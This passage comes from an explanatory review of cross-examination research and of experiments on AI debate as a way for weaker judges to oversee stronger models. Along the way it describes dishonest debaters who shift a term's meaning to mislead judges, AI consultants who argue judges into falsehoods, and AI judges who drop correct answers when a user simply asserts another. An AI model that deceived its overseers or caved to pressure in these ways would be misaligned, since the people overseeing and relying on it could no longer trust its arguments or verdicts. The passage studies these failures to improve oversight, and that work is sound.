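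Later experiments separated the effect of cross-examination from the effects of time and repetition. O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original questions again instead of cross-examining them. These children also became less accurate, but accuracy fell several times as much among those who were cross-examined. In an experiment by Righarts and colleagues, a new interviewer repeated the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children had apparently gone along with the cross-examiner but still remembered the event.

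That recovery suggests that re-examination could repair much of the damage, as it does in Fluet and Lanzi's model. Zajac and colleagues advise against relying on re-examination, because the new interviewer, unlike a lawyer, had been on the trip with the children. Also, in the trial transcripts they have read, lawyers sometimes did not re-examine a child even after a retraction.

There is also some evidence that cross-examination can help. In a study by Crossman and colleagues, experienced trial lawyers cross-examined 12 children aged three to five, after an interviewer had repeatedly asked them suggestive questions. Many of the children who had come to believe something false gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

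### Whether questioning helps the judge

Cross-examination can make a witness's final answers less accurate and still help the judge. If witnesses with good memories stick to their answers longer than other witnesses, or change them only after an unfair question, the judge can learn from the exchange.

A 1988 experiment by Turtle and Wells suggests that cross-examination can help jurors find the truth even when it makes witnesses' answers less accurate. Children and adults watched a film of a simulated abduction and answered questions about it the next day. All age groups answered cross-examination questions less accurately than direct ones. But when mock jurors watched recordings of the children's testimony and tried to work out what had happened in the film, the cross-examinations helped them more than the direct examinations did. Zajac and colleagues caution that Turtle and Wells did not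 describe their questions, so we can't tell how closely the questions resembled those asked in court.

Jurors may also allow for how a lawyer gets an answer. In another experiment by Zajac and Hayne, mock jurors read or heard about a child who retracted an allegation of abuse. The retraction significantly reduced convictions only if the questions had been suitable for a child. These jurors behaved somewhat like the sophisticated judge in the model, who knows that a partisan chose the questions.

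Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, directly tested whether cross-examination helps people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out of a set of photographs. For half of the students, the set did not include his photograph, so they picked the wrong person. The experimenter then told half of the witnesses, "Good job! You got the guy". Such praise is known to make mistaken witnesses more confident.

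All the witnesses then testified on video, under direct examination and then cross-examination. The cross-examiner asked each witness whether anyone had commented on their choice and, if so, pressed them on whether the comment had affected their testimony. Another 128 people each watched four witnesses and judged whether each had picked the right man. Half of these evaluators saw only the direct examination, and half also saw the cross-examination.

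| Witness | Evaluators saw | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard no praise | Direct examination | 66% | 36% |
| Heard no praise | Both | 75% | 30% |
| Heard praise | Direct examination | 64% | 53% |
| Heard praise | Both | 72% | 61% |

Praising witnesses made it much harder to tell accurate ones from mistaken ones, and cross-examination did not help. Among praised witnesses, the gap between accurate and mistaken ones was 11 percentage points whether or not evaluators saw the cross-examination. Among the other witnesses, the gap was wider for evaluators who saw it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

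The cross-examination did bring out the relevant facts. Every witness who had heard praise said so, and by the end 92% accepted that it might have influenced them. The evaluators either did not realise how much the praise mattered or, as Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest, took it as evidence that the witness was right. The witnesses could not help the evaluators much, because those who denied that the praise had raised their confidence were about as confident as those who admitted it.

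With only 64 evaluators in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or even 20 points. The cross-examiner also asked mainly about the praise, not about what the witness had seen. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the questions were broader. Some cross-examiners asked open questions. Others tried to draw out contradictions and slipped in false premises, such as by asking about a jacket the thief had not worn. Evaluators were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones after the adversarial questioning.

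So cross-examination sometimes helps a judge, but probably not when the witness is sincerely mistaken and the questions don't change that belief. Lebensfeld and Smalarz point out that Wigmore's claim was about distinguishing liars from truthful witnesses, and a mistaken eyewitness is not lying.

### A debater who keeps changing the meaning

Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to AI debate to stop dishonest debaters from using ambiguous words and choosing the meaning only after they saw which claim the opponent challenged. Debaters had adopted this tactic in response to earlier rules that made them state definite claims and argue about one at a time.

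Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into two parts: three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Either answer is reasonable alone, but together they count 5 twice.

An opponent can prevent this by asking in advance whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, because either answer shows which part of the argument to attack. If 5 is included, the two ranges overlap and the totals can't simply be added. If it isn't, the second range contains only one prime.

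Real concepts take more explaining than a number range. One physics question was about what happens to the water level when floating ice containing a large air bubble melts. A debater argued that the water would spill over because "the iceberg's displacement" would increase as the air escaped. This is true of the ice alone, which sinks lower, but the water level depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. The honest debater had trouble explaining this in the few hundred characters available, and the judge had to keep both meanings of the phrase in mind while reading.

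Simply asking the opponent for a definition might not help, because an opponent who can see where the debate is going will choose a convenient one. Barnes and Christiano's solution uses the fact that an AI system can be copied:

1. When a debater makes a claim, the system keeps a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent questions the copy about what the claim means, outside the main debate.
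3. The opponent uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to challenge.
4. If the debater later relies on a different meaning, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

The copy doesn't know which part the opponent will challenge, so it cannot tailor its answer. The debater has to settle on one meaning from the start or risk contradicting itself. The judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time. Judges also had instructions to rule against a debater if there was compelling evidence that it had lied, so exposure carried a penalty, which it doesn't in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

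In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions whose solutions may be exponentially long, far too long for a judge to read. A debater can instead ask separate copies of its opponent about small parts of the solution and show the judge any two answers that conflict, much as a detective might interview two suspects in separate rooms.

Barnes and Christiano's debaters were people, who can't be copied, so the rules had to imitate the effect of copying them. If an answer surprised the debater who asked the question, the two debaters returned to the earlier round, settled what the claim meant and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and Christiano thought cross-examination helped in several practice debates, but they did not measure its effect on judges' accuracy.

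### A copy compared with a human witness

A human witness remembers earlier questions when answering later ones. The children in Zajac and Hayne's experiment faced a series of challenges to each answer, and a lawyer in court can continue such challenges for hours. With an AI debater, an experimenter can put each question to a new copy that has no record of the other questions, then discard the copy, leaving the original unchanged.

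Copies also let an experimenter measure how much the wording of a question affects the answer. O'Neill and Zajac needed a separate group of children to find out what cross-examination did, and could learn only its average effect. With a model, an experimenter could ask one copy a neutral question and another a leading one, and find out whether the leading question changed that particular answer. The judge could then see when a model had given in to a leading question, even if models turn out to be no better than children at resisting them.

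Unlimited questions can make an honest debater look dishonest, because an honest model may not answer every question the same way twice. Suppose an honest debater's copies contradict it on 2% of questions. An opponent who privately asks 50 unrelated questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one contradiction (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and can then show the judge that one and leave out the other answers. Lawyers can do the same by choosing questions that honest witnesses will fail. Re-examination would be unusually easy in AI debate, since the debater could put the same question to 100 more copies. If 98 of them agreed with the debater, the contradiction would look like a slip.

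Cross-examination might also weaken debaters' incentive to find evidence, as it does in Fluet and Lanzi's model. If training rewards only winning, and searching for contradictions takes less effort than researching the question, debaters may learn to search for contradictions and neglect the research. Barnes and Christiano worried that debaters in training might never settle into a stable strategy. Their rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, and these aims conflict when the opponent is also a copy.

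Copies of a model share its misconceptions, so they will probably all express a false belief with the same confidence, and their agreement will make the belief look reliable. They would resemble Lebensfeld and Smalarz's mistaken witnesses, who weren't lying, so questioning them couldn't expose a lie. For a similar reason, cross-examination did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If a debater doesn't know which step of its own argument is wrong, its copies don't know either.

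## Do AI debates lead judges to more correct verdicts?

Barnes and Christiano never measured whether their debates made judges more accurate. Later experimenters did, using questions whose answers they knew, so we can count how many wrong verdicts a debate corrected and how many right ones it overturned. Nobody can do this for conference reviews.

### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues mostly used student debaters from New York University, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read. A debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so each round revealed less than 2% of an average story. The judges began with almost no idea which answer was right. By the end, they were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

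When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or at deceiving judges as a consultant. This fits their finding that in 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found.

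In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AIs clearly improved judges' accuracy, again with stories hidden from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine sets of questions, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. When the judge could not see the text, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the judge could see everything, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did a little better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

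### Finding a quotation and following an argument

A judge who has not read a story may still be able to understand the passages that matter once they are quoted. Suppose the question is why a captain turned back. If one debater quotes a line in which the captain learns that only one day's fuel is left, the judge can infer the reason without help. The debater's job is to search the story for such lines, and software confirms that the quotations are genuine.

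On a mathematics problem, the judge already has the full text. To help the judge, a debater has to supply a step of reasoning that the judge missed, and the judge has to recognise that it is sound. No software verifies the step, and the other debater can offer a false one that looks just as good.

In Kenton and colleagues' tests where the text was hidden from judges during the debate, every judge, including Gemma 7B, was more accurate after reading the text than after a debate about it. This shows that the judges needed little help with reasoning, and that debate only partly made up for not seeing the text. Debate could still be useful to a supervisor who has no time to read everything, but the result is weak evidence about supervisors who could read everything and not understand it.

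Debate also seems less helpful when compared with a single adviser who chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues' debater model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only the adviser mostly accepted its choice, right or wrong. Judges who heard a debate rejected many more of the model's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. Overall, the debate judges were no more accurate, and often less so.

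This need not make debate worse for training. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 questions out of 100:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 80 of 84 (95%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 83% |
| Debate | 73 of 84 (87%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 81% |

In these invented figures, the debate judge is slightly less accurate, but a model trained on the verdicts gains much more by being right.

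### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Unlike an obscure short story, COVID-19 is a subject on which many people already have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge whether specific claims about it were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

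The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o. They could cite web pages that the judge could not open, including pages of misinformation. The judge gave a verdict, questioned the debaters over three rounds and then gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell by 1.3 percentage points, to 60.0%, with consultancy.

The correction and overturning rates in this table follow from the shares of changed verdicts that Rahman and colleagues report.

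| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Debate outperformed consultancy, in which a lone consultant argues for one answer, only because it overturned fewer correct verdicts. It corrected no more wrong ones. Consultants who argued for a falsehood changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had started out right, while those who argued for the truth won over 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. The truth was therefore more persuasive even without an opponent.

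Both groups of judges gained about 7 points from debate. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with consultancy. The gains differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. There was no reliable difference between the groups in a statistical model that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person (*p* = 0.13).

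The comparison with consultancy is flawed because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may come from these judges being better and more practised. The rise from 63% to 70% doesn't depend on that comparison, though less careful judges might have gained less.

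Debate also made judges less overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). The judges' stated confidence was still less accurate than a constant guess of 70%, which would have scored 0.21 on the debates.

### People who were wrong about the science

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used ten lesser-known scientific topics, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the honest side maintained that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and cited Concorde. The other side claimed that the government had only funded research, and replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

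The five experiments had 507 human judges, but the main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading the debate (*p* = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Two other groups also read a debate and gave a new verdict before discussing it with anyone, so they provide further tests of the same effect.

| What the judges read | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
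|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Each of the three groups that read debates corrected about 35% of its wrong verdicts. Accuracy among the 324 people in these groups rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of the effect than the first group's 16 points, because that group started with unusually low accuracy and so had more errors to correct.

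As with COVID-19, consultancy corrected at least as many wrong verdicts as debate did, but it overturned far more right ones. It also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In a pooled sample of debate judges, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, so a supervisor could improve accuracy by discarding the less confident ones.

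Among the 92 people who judged alone, those who began with a false general belief about the topic improved from 20% correct before the debate to 44% after it, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who began with a true belief improved from 62% to 70%. Debate corrected similar shares of the wrong verdicts in the two groups, 36% and 33% respectively. The misinformed judges gained more because they had more wrong verdicts to correct.

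Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people answer a different question on the same topic. Another 89 people were right on 51% of questions before a debate and 58% of related questions after it. The result was not significantly better than chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues take it as a sign of transfer because judges also scored 58% on the question they had heard debated. But the difference in that comparison could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so they have not established that the benefit transfers.

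### AI judges who already knew the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. The table shows the five commercial models.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
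| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's six-point loss with debate is just short of significance (*p* = 0.068). It lost about eight points with a single adviser (consultancy), so debate was not clearly worse for it.

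All five of these judges corrected a larger share of their wrong verdicts than they overturned of their right ones, yet three became less accurate. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy breaks even only if it corrects wrong verdicts at 5.7 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.7. It overturned about 10% of its right verdicts, much like the first two groups of people, but they could do so and still become more accurate because they had started near 50%. If a judge corrected and overturned verdicts at the combined rates of all 324 people, debate would reduce its accuracy if it started above about 69%.

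People were less accurate judges than the AI models, even though the paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. The least accurate of the five models was right on 85% of the questions without any debate, while people were right on 59% after a debate. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training. The experiment provides little evidence about whether debate would help an AI judge with questions it finds as hard as people found these.

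To create AI judges that were wrong more often, Carro and colleagues instructed some to hold a false general belief and others a true one. Debate raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% when that model was assigned a false belief. The judges were instructed to answer from their assigned point of view, but to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that prioritized the first instruction could have used the debate to work out which answer suited its role, so these results may reflect role-playing as much as persuasion.

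Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, did badly for the simpler reason that their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first on the page and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Both debaters had written at the same time, so the order carried no information. An experimenter who showed such judges only one order could find either a large benefit or a large loss.

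Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as the human judges. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and told the debaters about these too. The debaters were copies of the same model, but they had web sources that the judge could not open, so this experiment is more like the hidden-text debates than like those of Carro and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, not with the judge's unaided answer.

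### More than one judge

Several judges voting together might make fewer mistakes than one. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 46% and 65%. Both gains are significant (*p* = 0.028). After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct verdicts than a simple majority, which is too few to show that it works better.

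Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individual judges have. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the probability that most of them are right is

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. At 59%, individual accuracy after a debate, it gives 63%, almost exactly what the groups achieved. At 48%, individual accuracy before the debate, it gives 47%. So voting produced the largest gain partly because it lowered accuracy before the debate. Voting could help only once the debate had brought individual judges above 50%.

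Group discussion did not make people more accurate. They were right 63% of the time just before talking for three to ten minutes and 62% afterwards, though their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. With two AI models in the discussion instead of other people, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

No panel method was significantly more accurate than the AI judges were before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. Most of these panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and others a false one. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most judges had been assigned the true belief.

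The reason seems to be conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority. In panels of copies, minority judges were also more likely to switch when they were right than when they were wrong. The table shows how often minority judges switched when the panel did not have to agree.

| Panel | Minority judges with the right answer | Minority judges with the wrong answer |
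|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three varied judges | 19% | 26% |
| Seven varied judges | 11% | 28% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, which would be evidence against Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The evidence is weak. In panels of three copies, the gap between right and wrong minorities was not significant, and the contrast between uniform and varied panels was clear only with seven judges. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly.

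Discussion did raise the accuracy of the varied panels of seven from 58% to 64%, compared with 61% before the debate. These panels mixed five models, and each judge was also assigned a different demographic background, so we can't tell which kind of variety mattered.

### Judging research that has no answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers. But someone supervising AI systems that do safety research would have to judge questions such as which of two projects is more worthwhile. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgments without a debate. They showed models 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and asked which proposal in each pair had been preferred by experienced safety researchers.

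The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had much chance to think. Researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search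 the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% on its lowest effort setting.

The researchers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of which proposal is better. The 77% applies only to pairs where one researcher was very confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before this selection, researchers who had rated the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time.

Baig and colleagues also ran, in effect, the test of discussion that Stelmakh and colleagues described for medical reviewers. Researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, and Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of another pair that had talked separately. Agreement between the pairs fell from 53% to 49%, though it should have risen if discussion led toward the truth. It rose from 59% to 68% among the most confident judgments, but these were few, and people could change their stated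 confidence after talking.

A debater could point out weaknesses that a judge of research proposals had missed, but these experiments did not test whether that would help. In training, a judge that cannot tell good proposals from bad would reward whichever debater better exploits its biases, such as a preference for one position on the page. Experimenters would also have trouble noticing this, because they could compare the verdicts only with the opinions of experts who often disagree.

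## Do further rounds add anything to the first criticism?

Most reviewers keep their scores after reading the authors' reply. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, AI judges changed their minds even less often after hearing replies to a criticism. The proposer-critic debates in those experiments resemble a paper, a review and a rebuttal, except that a third party gives the verdict and the experimenters know which verdict is correct.

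### A critic that is free to agree

The debaters worked on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the hidden solution exactly. The judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters.

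Elasky and colleagues compared four formats:

1. The judge saw only the proposer's answer.
2. In consultancy, the proposer also defended its answer in two speeches.
3. In a short debate, the judge saw the answer and the critic's first statement, which said whether the critic agreed and why.
4. In a full debate, the proposer and the critic then gave two speeches each.

The judge had to say whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues measured its performance with macro-F1 rather than accuracy because most of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored well on accuracy without catching any mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. The F1 score for wrong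 answers does the same for the answers the judge rejected. If 75 out of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 75% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

### What the rebuttals changed

The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1, then how the verdicts changed when the judge read the later speeches as well as the critic's first statement. The last two columns are calculated from the changes in verdicts and error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. An asterisk marks a gain that is not statistically significant.

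| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Verdicts unchanged by rebuttals | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4* | 93.6% | 37 | 26 |
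| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2* | 86.6% | 67 | 65 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. That statement made the Qwen3.5-35B judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong program, and no less likely to accept a correct one. The rebuttals changed 36 of its 976 verdicts, slightly more often for the worse than for the better, though the difference could easily be chance. They also doubled the amount of text and nearly tripled the cost, from about 2 cents a problem to 6.

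Rebuttals did sway the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. As a result, it wrongly rejected fewer answers but wrongly accepted more, and the two effects cancelled out.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it.

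Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained. After seeing the critic's statement, these judges scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain.

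Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts to find out whether the judges had checked the arguments. Opus looked for independent work by the judge, such as tracing the program on an example. The table shows how often it found such work.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Short debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
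| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less when a critic was present. No person has verified these ratings, but a few misread transcripts could not explain a drop from 82% to 31%.

In one debate, the critic used its final speech to point to an input that proved the program wrong. Given zero, the program printed 4 instead of 1. The gpt-oss-20B judge did not test the program on that input. It wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

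Debate also uses more computing than consultancy, which might have explained the gains. As a preliminary check, Elasky and colleagues doubled the consultancy on two of the programming pairs, with two consultants each independently writing and defending an answer. The second consultant did not make up for the lack of an independent check. Adding one made no significant difference with the Qwen3.5-35B judge (+2.1 points, *p* = 0.24) and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.6 points (*p* = 0.003).

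Debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, simpler instructions cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3. With Qwen3.5-122B, it was 3.3 points under the original instructions and a statistically insignificant 1.9 under the simpler ones. Debate scores hardly changed in these tests, and the gap shrank because the judges did better in consultancy. A full debate did not score higher than a short one under any of the four combinations of judge and instructions.

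Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs cannot establish a general rule. In each pair, the two conditions also either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. And the three pairs that gained were the most capable ones, so general ability could explain both the checking and the gains.

### Earlier experiments with one to six rounds

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story of some 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw short excerpts that the writers had chosen, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments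 did not improve accuracy further.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where new writers attacked the original arguments and judges had five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only excerpts, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was significant. When Parrish and colleagues paid judges more for abstaining if unsure, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

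These judges could look for the answer in the story themselves. Debate did help when Khan and colleagues hid the story from judges, but in debates of up to six rounds, AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy changed little as the debate went on, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their main experiments because that was the shortest debate in which a debater could criticise its opponent and then defend itself.

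The AI judges were also more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could both quote and argue, because argument gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade.

Replies can still matter. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that in 26% of them the honest debater had not adequately answered the opponent. In 67%, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Debaters also often repeated a quotation in later rounds instead of finding a new one, and a round that mostly repeats earlier material cannot add much.

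### AI judges that give way to a reply

Human reviewers may be too reluctant to accept a rebuttal. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that AI models can accept one too readily. They tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer and reasoning from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs. In one version of the test, a user sent the opposing reasoning as a reply. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them.

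The table gives averages for the eight models. The last column is the initial accuracy above which changing answers at these rates would make a model less accurate.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 56% | 31% | 64% |
| As a user's reply, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 59% |
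| As a user's reply, "The answer should be…" | 93% | 76% | 55% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a reply, while GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. The most persuasive reply was a user simply asserting another answer without giving reasons, which succeeded 85% of the time. A formally worded request to consider the same answer, also without reasons, succeeded 24% of the time.

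The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment read a finished transcript, which is closer to seeing the answers side by side. The danger is greater for an AI reviewer that gives a score and then hears from a disappointed author. Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants a model to correct itself to start a new session and ask it to evaluate the disagreement.

Judges may also change their verdicts just because someone asks them again. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examines panels of AI judges that discuss a verdict. About 93% of the movement toward unanimity happened in the first round, and accuracy barely changed. Judges that reconsidered without seeing anyone else's view still moved about 80% as far toward unanimity in that round. To show that a rebuttal changed a verdict, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that reconsiders without reading one.

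### Why the rebuttals had so little effect

One possible reason is that the critic had already told the judge nearly everything it knew in its first criticism. The error rates in Elasky and colleagues' short debates support this for the three pairs that gained. A proposer's defence can help only if the judge is about to reject a right answer, and after the critic's first statement these judges did that in 0% to 3.4% of cases. They more often accepted a wrong answer, usually because the critic had missed the flaw too.

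The rules also prevented critics from changing sides during a debate. In one case, a critic rejected a correct puzzle answer because it had misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its objection. A critic free to withdraw might have passed the correction on to the judge. Instead, the judge had to check the row.

For the two pairs that did not gain, the more plausible explanation is that the judges could not use the exchange. They seldom checked the criticism, and when Qwen3-4B changed its verdict after the rebuttals, it was right about as often as wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. When two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8%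 worse. However, this pattern comes from a single pair of advisers.

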